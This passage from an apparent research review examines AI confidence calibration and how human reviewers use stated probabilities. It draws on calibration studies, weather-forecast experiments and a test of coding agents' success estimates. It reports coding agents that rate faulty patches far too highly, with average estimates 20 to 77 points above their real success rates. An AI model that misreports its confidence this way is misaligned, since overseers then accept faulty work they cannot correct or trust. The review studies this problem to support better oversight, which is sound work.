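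RLCR training after this step gave an ECE of 0.086 on mathematics, compared with 0.145 without it. On eight sets of general questions, unlike the mathematics used in training, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose slightly, from 0.694 to 0.713. Accuracy did not fall. The fine-tuning therefore also helped on new tasks, but calibration error there was still about twice that on mathematics.

### Calibration on familiar data

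Researchers knew about this gap before language models came into wide use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs blurred or otherwise distorted in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. One calibration method they tested was temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence figures by a single constant fitted on ordinary images. It worked well on ordinary and mildly distorted images, but calibration error grew substantially as the distortion increased.

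Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up better, and five networks provided most of the benefit. No method removed the problem. When Ovadia and colleagues showed images that weren't digits to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still gave high confidence to some digit.

Calibration training for language models has a similar limit. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on questions like those in its training, but averaged 0.21 on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The ordinarily trained model did much worse on those six sets, averaging 0.46, while the base model it started from averaged 0.40. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high.

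The AUROC, however, barely changed, from 0.69 on the familiar questions to an average of 0.68 on the others. The model ranked its answers about as well on new subjects, but a given confidence figure no longer corresponded to the same accuracy. A reviewer who reads a fixed 25 patches could therefore still use the figures, but one who follows the 80% rule would first need some results from the new kind of task to correct them.

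Damani and colleagues also used a check that needs no answer key. If a question has one right answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it might give should add up to no more than 100%. On familiar questions, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions, they often exceeded 100% because the model gave contradictory answers on different attempts and was highly confident in each.

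### What a model learns about its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made their predictions before answering and wrote no reasoning. After training, the predictions came from a probe reading the model's activations, so the results show what a model can learn about itself but not how well it can put that into words. The test questions always came from different topics than the training questions. The untrained models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04), while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73.

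Yax and colleagues then compared the trained predictions with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. With M options to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M)

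H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always chooses the same option. Suppose a model gives B 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if C is right, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

The predictions followed accuracy when the test questions were close to the training data. For one model trained on arithmetic, predictions on new arithmetic questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic topics resembled each other, and the test questions fell between the easier and harder training questions in difficulty. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on a new area of medicine, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Predictions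 from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency rather than accuracy when the models were tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, measured by text similarity, the more the prediction reflected consistency instead of accuracy.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models use two kinds of self-knowledge. On familiar topics, a model learns its own track record, as an outside observer could. For instance, it may learn that it usually gets long multiplications wrong. On unfamiliar topics it has no track record, so it relies on how strongly it leans towards one answer, a signal available for any question.

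That signal is useful because a competent model that always gives the same answer is usually right. This is why the predictions on new medical topics still had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. But the signal fails for the errors an overseer most needs to catch. On many medical questions the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and its predictions for those questions were far too high. They never went below 25%, the score for guessing, although the model's accuracy on those questions was near zero.

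Yax and colleagues argue that some of these errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. A model trained on text that contains mistakes can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, with the same internal signal for both. In the patch example, an agent might be wrong about how a company's software stores dates. It would then write the same faulty patch every time and report 95% confidence in it. Only someone with outside information, such as a test result or a customer's complaint, could tell that patch from a good one.

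The same limit applies to methods that deliberately calibrate a model to its own consistency. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do this because it requires no answer key. They take two responses to each of many questions, record whether the two agree, and use the results to adjust the model's confidence, so that answers marked 80% are those that a second attempt would repeat about 80% of the time. Among answers marked with confidence c,

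|share right − c| ≤ |agreement rate − c| + |share right − agreement rate|

The method can reduce only the difference between the stated confidence, c, and the rate at which answers agree with a second attempt. If answers marked 90% agree with a second attempt 90% of the time but only 70% of them are right, the remaining error is 20 points, and more agreement data would not reveal it. Across nine reasoning models and five tasks, agreement was a good enough guide to correctness that the method substantially improved calibration. It would be weaker on tasks where a model is systematically mistaken.

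Larger models may do better than the ones Yax and colleagues studied, which had to answer without reasoning. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, two current models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between attempts did, so it must have reflected something besides consistency. But trivia is familiar to these models, so they may have been drawing on something like a track record, as Yax and colleagues would expect.

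### Training that carries over in part

Finlay and colleagues got better results on new tasks by asking the model for its confidence twice. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state one probability when it has seen only the question and another after it has reasoned and answered. The first is trained to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether that particular answer was right. The first can't reflect the quality of an answer that doesn't exist yet, so training it on a single outcome would mostly add noise.

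The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on mathematics problems. The confidence figures are those it gave after answering. The accuracy and AUROC columns are for CALIBER.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 82% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.80 |
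| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (difficult short facts) | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.67 |

CALIBER was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, which shows that the drop on unfamiliar subjects is not inevitable. The 7-billion-parameter model was less well calibrated on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.093. Calibration was worst on SimpleQA, where the larger model got only 5% of the answers right. Its ECE of 0.399 implies that its average confidence was around 45%. Its Brier score was 0.214, while always stating 5% confidence would have given a score of 0.047.

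Another result shows the risk of judging a model by its calibration on familiar tasks. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the targets swapped, training the early figure on single outcomes and the later one on success rates. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028. On SimpleQA it was far worse, with 0.529 compared with 0.296, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the wrong version.

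Calibrated distillation addresses a different source of overconfidence. In the distillation that Zhang and colleagues studied, a model learns by imitating a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. That information justifies the copy's confidence, but the model learns to express the same confidence without having it. After such training, an 8-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 99.6% on tasks that involved using software tools, but it got only 67.6% of them right.

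The remedy keeps the copy's reasoning but replaces its confidence. The model attempts each question several times without the extra information, and its success rate becomes the confidence to imitate. On the tool-use tasks, this removed nearly all the overconfidence. When a model trained this way on tool use was tested on chemistry questions, its ECE was 0.358, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning a "generalizable meta-skill", which overstates the result, since the average error was still 36 points. Continuing the training on chemistry lowered ECE to 0.126, while ordinary distillation on the same questions left it at 0.513. This suggests that the model needed to learn how often it succeeded at chemistry, in addition to practising the subject.

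### Frontier models on unusual judgements

More recent results don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' further claim that overconfidence persists however capable models become. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a story, paper, review or online comment and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tended to be underconfident. They named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon did so in just over 3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence but was right only 5% of the time.

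On another unusual task, no model's confidence was much use for telling whether its answer was right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could judge an author's age from their writing. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 68%, varied little, and had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88% throughout. The paper found that confidence figures were more useful for identifying which model had given them than for predicting whether the answer was right.

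The two tasks may differ in how well the model can detect that it is guessing. It can base its confidence on whether it recognises an author's style, but an impression that a text sounds young may be much the same whether it is right or wrong. Whatever the explanation, good calibration on one unfamiliar task doesn't guarantee good calibration on the next.

### Before, during and after a repair

Coding agents face a harder version of the problem, because success depends on dozens of actions instead of one answer. The study by Kaddour and colleagues that supplied the Open Library patch is the most detailed test of whether agents can predict their own success. Its 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. The inspecting agent, which ran on the same model as the coding agent, gave estimates before, during and after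 the work. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and gave two estimates, one after an ordinary review and one after instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
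|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is at least 20 points too high, and Gemini's estimate before the work is 77 points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the patches that failed had estimates of at least 70%, so a reviewer who accepted patches at that threshold would have let most of the failures through. Only 11% of the patches that worked had estimates below 30%.

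The Brier scores are stronger evidence for the same point. Always forecasting a model's success rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the model. After an ordinary review, the models scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, in the order of the table. All three still did worse than the constant forecast after looking for bugs.

Overconfidence would matter less if the estimates ranked the patches well. The next table gives the AUROCs, which measure this ranking, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them. Each interval shows the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

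| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Only one of the reported intervals clearly excludes 0.5. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the sample is too small to distinguish a useless ranking from a moderately helpful one. A very good ranking is unlikely, though, because no interval reaches 0.8.

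All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterwards. The differences are well within the margin of error, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract the model from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting inside another program. After seeing a tidy patch, the model estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

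Stated confidence depends heavily on when someone asks for it. Claude's average was 64% before the work, 17% after three quarters of the steps, and 61% once the patch was finished, while its actual success rate was 27%. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's cases and 71% of GPT's, but it fell whether or not the agent went on to succeed. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. An overseer who stopped every run in which confidence was falling would have stopped most of the successful ones too.

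### Looking for bugs and simple recalibration

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Asking for bugs also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

A lower ECE could mean that the agent found real faults, or only that the instruction to look for bugs lowered all its estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, so the instruction seems to have lowered them regardless of whether the patch worked. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that the search found something useful, though neither difference is statistically significant. The Open Library patch, where looking for bugs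 exposed the exact fault, is therefore a good example of what the method can do, but not a typical result.

Arithmetic can lower the figures with less work. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating estimates to outcomes, to GPT's ordinary reviews. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the ranking stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.58. When a ranking is that weak, calibrated estimates have to stay fairly close to the overall success rate, here 35%. A reviewer who checks everything marked below 80% would therefore go from accepting many bad patches to checking practically every patch, which is much safer but saves no time.

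The correction also depends on the next batch of repairs being like the last. Suppose the company gives the agent harder repairs, of which only 15% work, and the agent's estimates don't change. The corrected figures would still be near 35%, about 20 points too high. Conversely, a more capable model that gave the same estimates would look better calibrated because more of its patches worked, even if it was no better at telling which ones would work.

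Asking several models doesn't solve this. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Different models can evidently make the same optimistic mistake, so a second opinion from another company's model is weaker evidence than it seems.

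These results may underestimate what an agent could do in practice, because the reviewing agents could not run tests. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested. But a smaller 2026 study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash found a similar divide between types of task. The models' confidence helped identify errors in answers to structured questions, but was of little use for software repairs. The exact figures may not apply to other models.

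### Other signals from agents

An agent could also report its confidence as it works and sees the results of its actions. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected such reports at each step of long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and ECE had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Confidence predicted failure poorly early on and became more useful near the end. Kaddour and colleagues found slightly better early rankings, which seems to conflict with this result, but those differences may be due to chance. The agents in *Last Step Matters* had also learned from the results of their tool calls by the end, while the reviewing agents in the other study had only a patch to read.

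*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to report, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything so far, rather than the probability that each step is correct, because a long task often has many valid routes to a solution. The paper also warns against measuring such reports by pooling all steps from all runs. For example, if confidence declined steadily in every run and failed runs lasted longer, low confidence would correlate with failure in the pooled data even if confidence at any particular step didn't help predict the outcome. Confidence might also reflect only which tasks are easy, which would still help a reviewer choose among 100 different repairs but wouldn't help an agent detect that its current attempt had gone wrong.

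Developers with access to a model's internals can estimate its confidence without relying on what it states. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested this with two small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Confidence read from the agents' internal representations had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. These agents' internal representations therefore contain some information about success on whole tasks that is missing from their token probabilities. Most companies that use commercial agents can't use this method because they have no access to the model's internals.

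A company could instead train a separate program to watch an agent's steps and predict the outcome, but that predictor may also be miscalibrated when the company switches to a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested such a predictor on software repairs by ten agents, each time training it without data from the agent being tested. The predictor's calibration did not break down in general, but two errors persisted through every check on these repairs. The predictor was about 14 points too confident when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points too confident when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. An average across agents would have hidden both errors. A second set of tasks, TerminalBench, did not confirm either one. The predictor made no success predictions for GPT-5 mini there, and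 the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the standard Cao had set in advance. A company that adopts a new agent would need to check the predictor's output against that agent's results before using it to decide which patches to skip reviewing.

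## How people read and use stated probabilities

Premise 4 is that people can act sensibly on stated probabilities. A well-calibrated figure doesn't help if the reviewer misreads it, or reads it correctly and still checks the wrong patches. Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, intelligence analysis and climate science, where experts have reported uncertainty to other people for decades.

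### Weather forecasts with and without probabilities

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), University of Washington psychologists Joslyn and LeClerc concluded from experiments that people make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment of this kind in full.

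In this experiment, 304 students each ran an imaginary company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. Students who finished with enough of their budget left earned real money. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or 16.7%. The reviewer of patches faces almost the same choice, but checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%.

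Each student saw the forecasts in one of four forms. For the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts, the table shows the expected daily cost of their decisions above that of the best policy, and how much they trusted the forecasts.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Example | Extra cost per day | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice | "Salting is recommended" | $293 | 2.21 |
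| A percentage | "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.58 |
| A frequency | Freezing on "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who saw either kind of probability made significantly better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. They salted on 77% of the days when salting was worthwhile and 16% of the days when it wasn't, compared with 70% and 26% for students without probabilities.

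However, hardly anyone worked out the right threshold. Only two of the 155 students who had probabilities and described their strategy mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. The few who reported a cut-off salted, on average, only when the chance of freezing reached about 31%, or 27 days in 100. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't, apparently because a 20% chance sounded small enough to ignore. Similarly, a reviewer might accept a patch marked 78% because it sounds fairly safe, even though an error would do enough harm to justify a check.

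The company could do this arithmetic for the reviewer. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing a detailed AI signal with a few bands, whose boundaries the designer chooses to offset people's biases. For patches, one band might cover everything below 80%. But in the salting experiment, advice that already applied the best threshold did not significantly improve decisions. LeClerc suggests that students may have distrusted the advice because it relied on assumptions about how much risk they would accept, and nobody had explained the threshold to them. A band might work better if the reviewer could see where its boundary was and why.

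Later work broadly supports the case for probabilities. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a continually updated review, concludes that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that this information generally improves decisions. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, adds that the benefits do not depend on higher education. An overseer of AI may not do as well, because the probabilities that coding agents state are often unreliable. The students in LeClerc's study saw reliable figures, since LeClerc generated the night temperatures from the stated probabilities.

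### What "likely" means to different readers

An agent can also state its confidence in words, which is how most people prefer to express uncertainty. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he told a senior State Department official this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

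Kent and a colleague drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Some analysts welcomed it, but others objected that it gave ordinary language a false precision, and Kent gave up on having it printed in every estimate. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed the intelligence community and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

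The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a table in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how well the public in 24 countries understands these terms. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the results from almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If reviewers read an agent's words the same way, they might take "very likely right" to mean 75% and check a patch needlessly. They would also overestimate the chance that the agent's worst patches are right.

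Putting the numbers next to the words helps readers interpret them as intended. Some of Budescu's participants read "very likely (greater than 90%)", while the others had only a link to the table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions 40% of the time with the numbers in the text and 27% with the link. Participants opened the table only one time in eight.

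Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. They asked each person what range of probabilities the writers meant, then measured how much that range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. Linking to a table, or showing a note when the reader moved the mouse over the word, did not substantially improve the overlap. An agent's interface should therefore show the figure itself rather than put it on a help page.

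The overlap measure is strict, which may partly explain why overlap was only 66% even when the sentence included the numerical range. Someone who takes "very unlikely", officially 5% to 20%, to mean 1% to 15% gets an overlap of only 53%. Some readers may also have doubted the writers' judgement and substituted their own. The IPCC's ranges are harder still to interpret, because "likely" covers everything above 66% and so includes "very likely". *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, a systematic review, found that people understood ranges better when they had both a lower and an upper numerical bound.

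Expressions of uncertainty without numbers can also affect how much people rely on AI answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier finding that people relied less on wrong AI answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective at reducing this reliance.

### Percentages, frequencies and dots

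A percentage can seem abstract when it describes a single event, such as a 20% chance that a road will freeze tonight, because the event will either happen or not. A frequency format gives a count instead, such as 20 days out of 100. Its supporters argue that counts are closer to how people learn about chance, which is by seeing how often things happen.

In LeClerc's experiment, students given frequencies did slightly better than those given percentages, but the difference was not statistically significant. LeClerc's explanation is that people already think of a weather forecast as one of many similar ones, so they can easily read a percentage as a count.

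A code reviewer may have no such set of cases in mind. A reviewer told that "fifteen out of 100 patches like this fail" may not know whether "like this" means all patches by this agent, those in the same part of the program, or those with the same stated confidence. If the company has kept records, it can settle this by reporting how past patches with the same stated confidence turned out. Without records, the frequency is just the agent's percentage reworded to sound as if it came from past results.

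A quantile dot plot uses the same idea for quantities, such as temperatures or times. Suppose a forecaster stacks 20 dots along a temperature scale to show where tonight's low might fall, with each dot representing a 5% chance. If four dots are at or below freezing, the chance of freezing is 4 in 20, or 20%. Readers can count the dots below any other temperature in the same way. This format would suit an agent's estimate of how many hours a repair will take. For a patch that is either right or wrong, the dots would give the same information as a single percentage.

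### High, medium and low confidence in AI advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an answer supposedly from an AI system, labelled as high, moderate or slight confidence. They could then change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right for ten of the puzzles.

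On eight puzzles, the confidence matched the advice, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, it was mismatched, meaning it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. On the other five, it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles but by only 2 points on the mismatched ones.

The matched advice that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated is closer to perfectly discriminating. A calibrated system should sometimes be wrong when it is confident. The sorted reports from the earlier example are perfectly calibrated, yet by the paper's definition 16 of the 100 patches would count as miscalibrated: the three faulty ones marked 95% and the 13 good ones marked 32.5%. The experiment compares cases in which confidence matched the correctness of the advice with cases in which it did not, so it does not show that improving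 an agent's calibration would raise a reviewer's accuracy by 20 points.

The study by Fregosi and colleagues does show how readily people follow stated confidence. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times, so it was almost useless as a guide. Nobody told the participants this, and they used it anyway. When participants had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they switched 0.46 times as often as they held firm if the AI's confidence was high, and 0.14 times as often if it was low. When they had a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they held firm 6.29 times as often as they switched if its confidence was low, and 0.54 times as often if it was high.

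The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the matched and mismatched sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order. Differences in difficulty or learning may explain some of the gap. But the results suggest that most people who see an agent's inflated figures will use them without noticing that they are inflated.

Participants also found confident advice more useful, rating high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the confidence matched the advice made much less difference, with ratings of 2.21 and 2.09. A company that asked its customers which version of an agent they preferred might therefore choose one that sounded too sure.

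Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of percentages partly because earlier studies disagreed about which percentages count as high confidence. One treated 75% as high and another as medium. A number avoids the confusion over words such as "likely", but people still have to decide whether it is high enough. That decision should depend on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed fault does, but the salting experiment suggests that people rarely make this calculation.

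If people respond too weakly to honest figures, exaggerating the figures might compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that making an AI system appear more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions. That might work for one known group of users making one kind of decision. But a reviewer who applied the 80% rule to exaggerated figures would miss faults, and so would any program that used the figures to sort patches. It would be safer to keep the honest figure and change how the interface presents it.

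### Showing confidence or hiding it

The puzzle experiment compared good confidence labels with bad ones, but a company must also decide whether to display confidence at all. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested how displaying confidence affected 135 people, who each identified objects in 192 distorted images. Participants answered alone, then saw the advice of one of three image classifiers and gave a final answer. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one was about equal and one was better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw all 16 options shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

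Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, accuracy would be about 82% with the best classifier's confidence shown and about 75% with the worst's.

The display also changed how often people gave up their first answer. It raised the odds of switching by 56% with the worst classifier, so people relied more on the one they should have trusted least, and lowered the odds by 30% with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration was responsible, because the worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, but their design can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The shaded display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which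 may have had its own effect.

Coding agents can also be both inaccurate and badly calibrated, like those that Kaddour and colleagues tested. A reviewer who saw the agents' uncorrected probabilities would be in a similar position to the people with the worst classifier.

Even reasonable uncertainty information may not help by itself. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) found that showing people a model's uncertainty along with its recommendations brought no improvement in joint performance over showing the recommendations alone. When the researchers also explained what people and the AI system were each good at, participants more often relied on themselves when they were right to, and overall performance improved somewhat. This makes sense because people can infer from low confidence that the AI may be wrong, but not whether they would do better. A reviewer who sees "40%" confidence in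 a patch also needs to know how to check it or whom to ask.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that an imperfect uncertainty signal can do more harm than good. It included a study in which 210 people worked on a puzzle with an AI partner. The partner's hedging affected their decisions, but it had to come at the right moments to be useful, and the model's own uncertainty estimates were not accurate enough to time it well.

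### The overseer's own confidence

People weigh an AI's confidence against their own. Suppose an agent is 75% sure that a patch is right, while a reviewer who has skimmed it is 90% sure that it is wrong. If both figures are accurate, the reviewer has a good reason to reject the patch. But if the agent's figure is calibrated and reviewers who feel 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, the reviewer will reject the patch even though the agent's judgement is more reliable.

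People tend to be less likely to adopt an AI system's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had disagreed with an AI system. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the system's answer. The researchers added this analysis afterwards and the sample was small, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also found that confident people switched less.

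Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers instead of the AI's confidence. They first had people predict others' incomes with an AI system's help, and found that people made more errors when their confidence did not match whether they were right. They then compared three remedies without any AI involved: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to think of their answers as bets, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering why they might be wrong and receiving feedback both worked, but people found the former mentally demanding.

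When Ma and colleagues brought the AI advice back, people with better-calibrated confidence performed better overall. They rejected correct advice less often, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as before, and accepting wrong advice is the error that lets faulty patches into the product.

### Confidence marked within an answer

Separate confidence figures for each part of an answer could show people which parts are doubtful. To test how people use such detail, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

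One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own number. The fourth saw individual words coloured according to their token probabilities.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, but they did change how people behaved. Those who saw coloured words agreed with the model on 73% of the questions, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw the diagram checked less than this second group, clicking links on about 32% of the questions instead of 56% and searching the web on 25% instead of 34%. The diagram and the single figure both made people less confident in their own final answers.

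Less checking might have been good if people had skipped only unnecessary checks and so kept the same accuracy with less effort. Accuracy was similar, at 64.6% compared with 65.7%, but the study found no significant difference in the time people took. So the diagram seems to have led people to spend their effort on studying the model's account of its uncertainty instead of on outside sources, which would be dangerous whenever that account is wrong.

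The results do not show that detailed figures are a bad idea in general. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, and deliberately left its uncertainty estimates unchanged, including any overconfidence. The displays differed in design and method of estimating uncertainty as well as in level of detail. Some of the coloured words may also have marked only uncertainty about wording. A figure for each requirement of a patch, backed by a good record, might do better. But a designer can't assume that more detail will make people more careful.

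### Learning to trust or ignore a signal

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a reviewer may see an agent's figures every working day. Over time, the reviewer will interpret "85%" based on what happened to earlier patches marked 85%.

Early errors can reduce trust even after accuracy improves. LeClerc's students who saw the less accurate forecasts first later rated their trust in the more accurate ones at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among students who saw the more accurate ones first. They also made worse decisions with the more accurate forecasts, and having a probability no longer made a significant difference. The stated probabilities had been reliable throughout. The early forecasts missed by more degrees, but they also came with higher chances of freezing that reflected this. An agent whose first assignments are difficult could similarly lose a reviewer's trust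 even if it reports its uncertainty accurately.

People can also learn from experience to correct for bad figures, if they see the outcomes. In the earlier example of inflated reports, the agent marks patches at 85% when only about a third of them work. A reviewer who checked five of these patches would typically find three or four faulty. If the figure were accurate, the chance of finding at least three faulty would be less than 3%, so the reviewer would soon have good reason to distrust it. But a reviewer who believes the figure and follows the 80% rule never checks those patches. They learn about the faults only when customers complain, perhaps months later and without any reminder of what the agent had reported.

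Small errors are much harder to notice. If 95% of a group of patches are right, a reviewer who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding no faults. After several batches without a fault, the reviewer could easily decide that checking is a waste of time. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which studies how beliefs about an AI system change with use, cites Lu and Yin's finding that people who get little feedback use rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on the system too much or too little.

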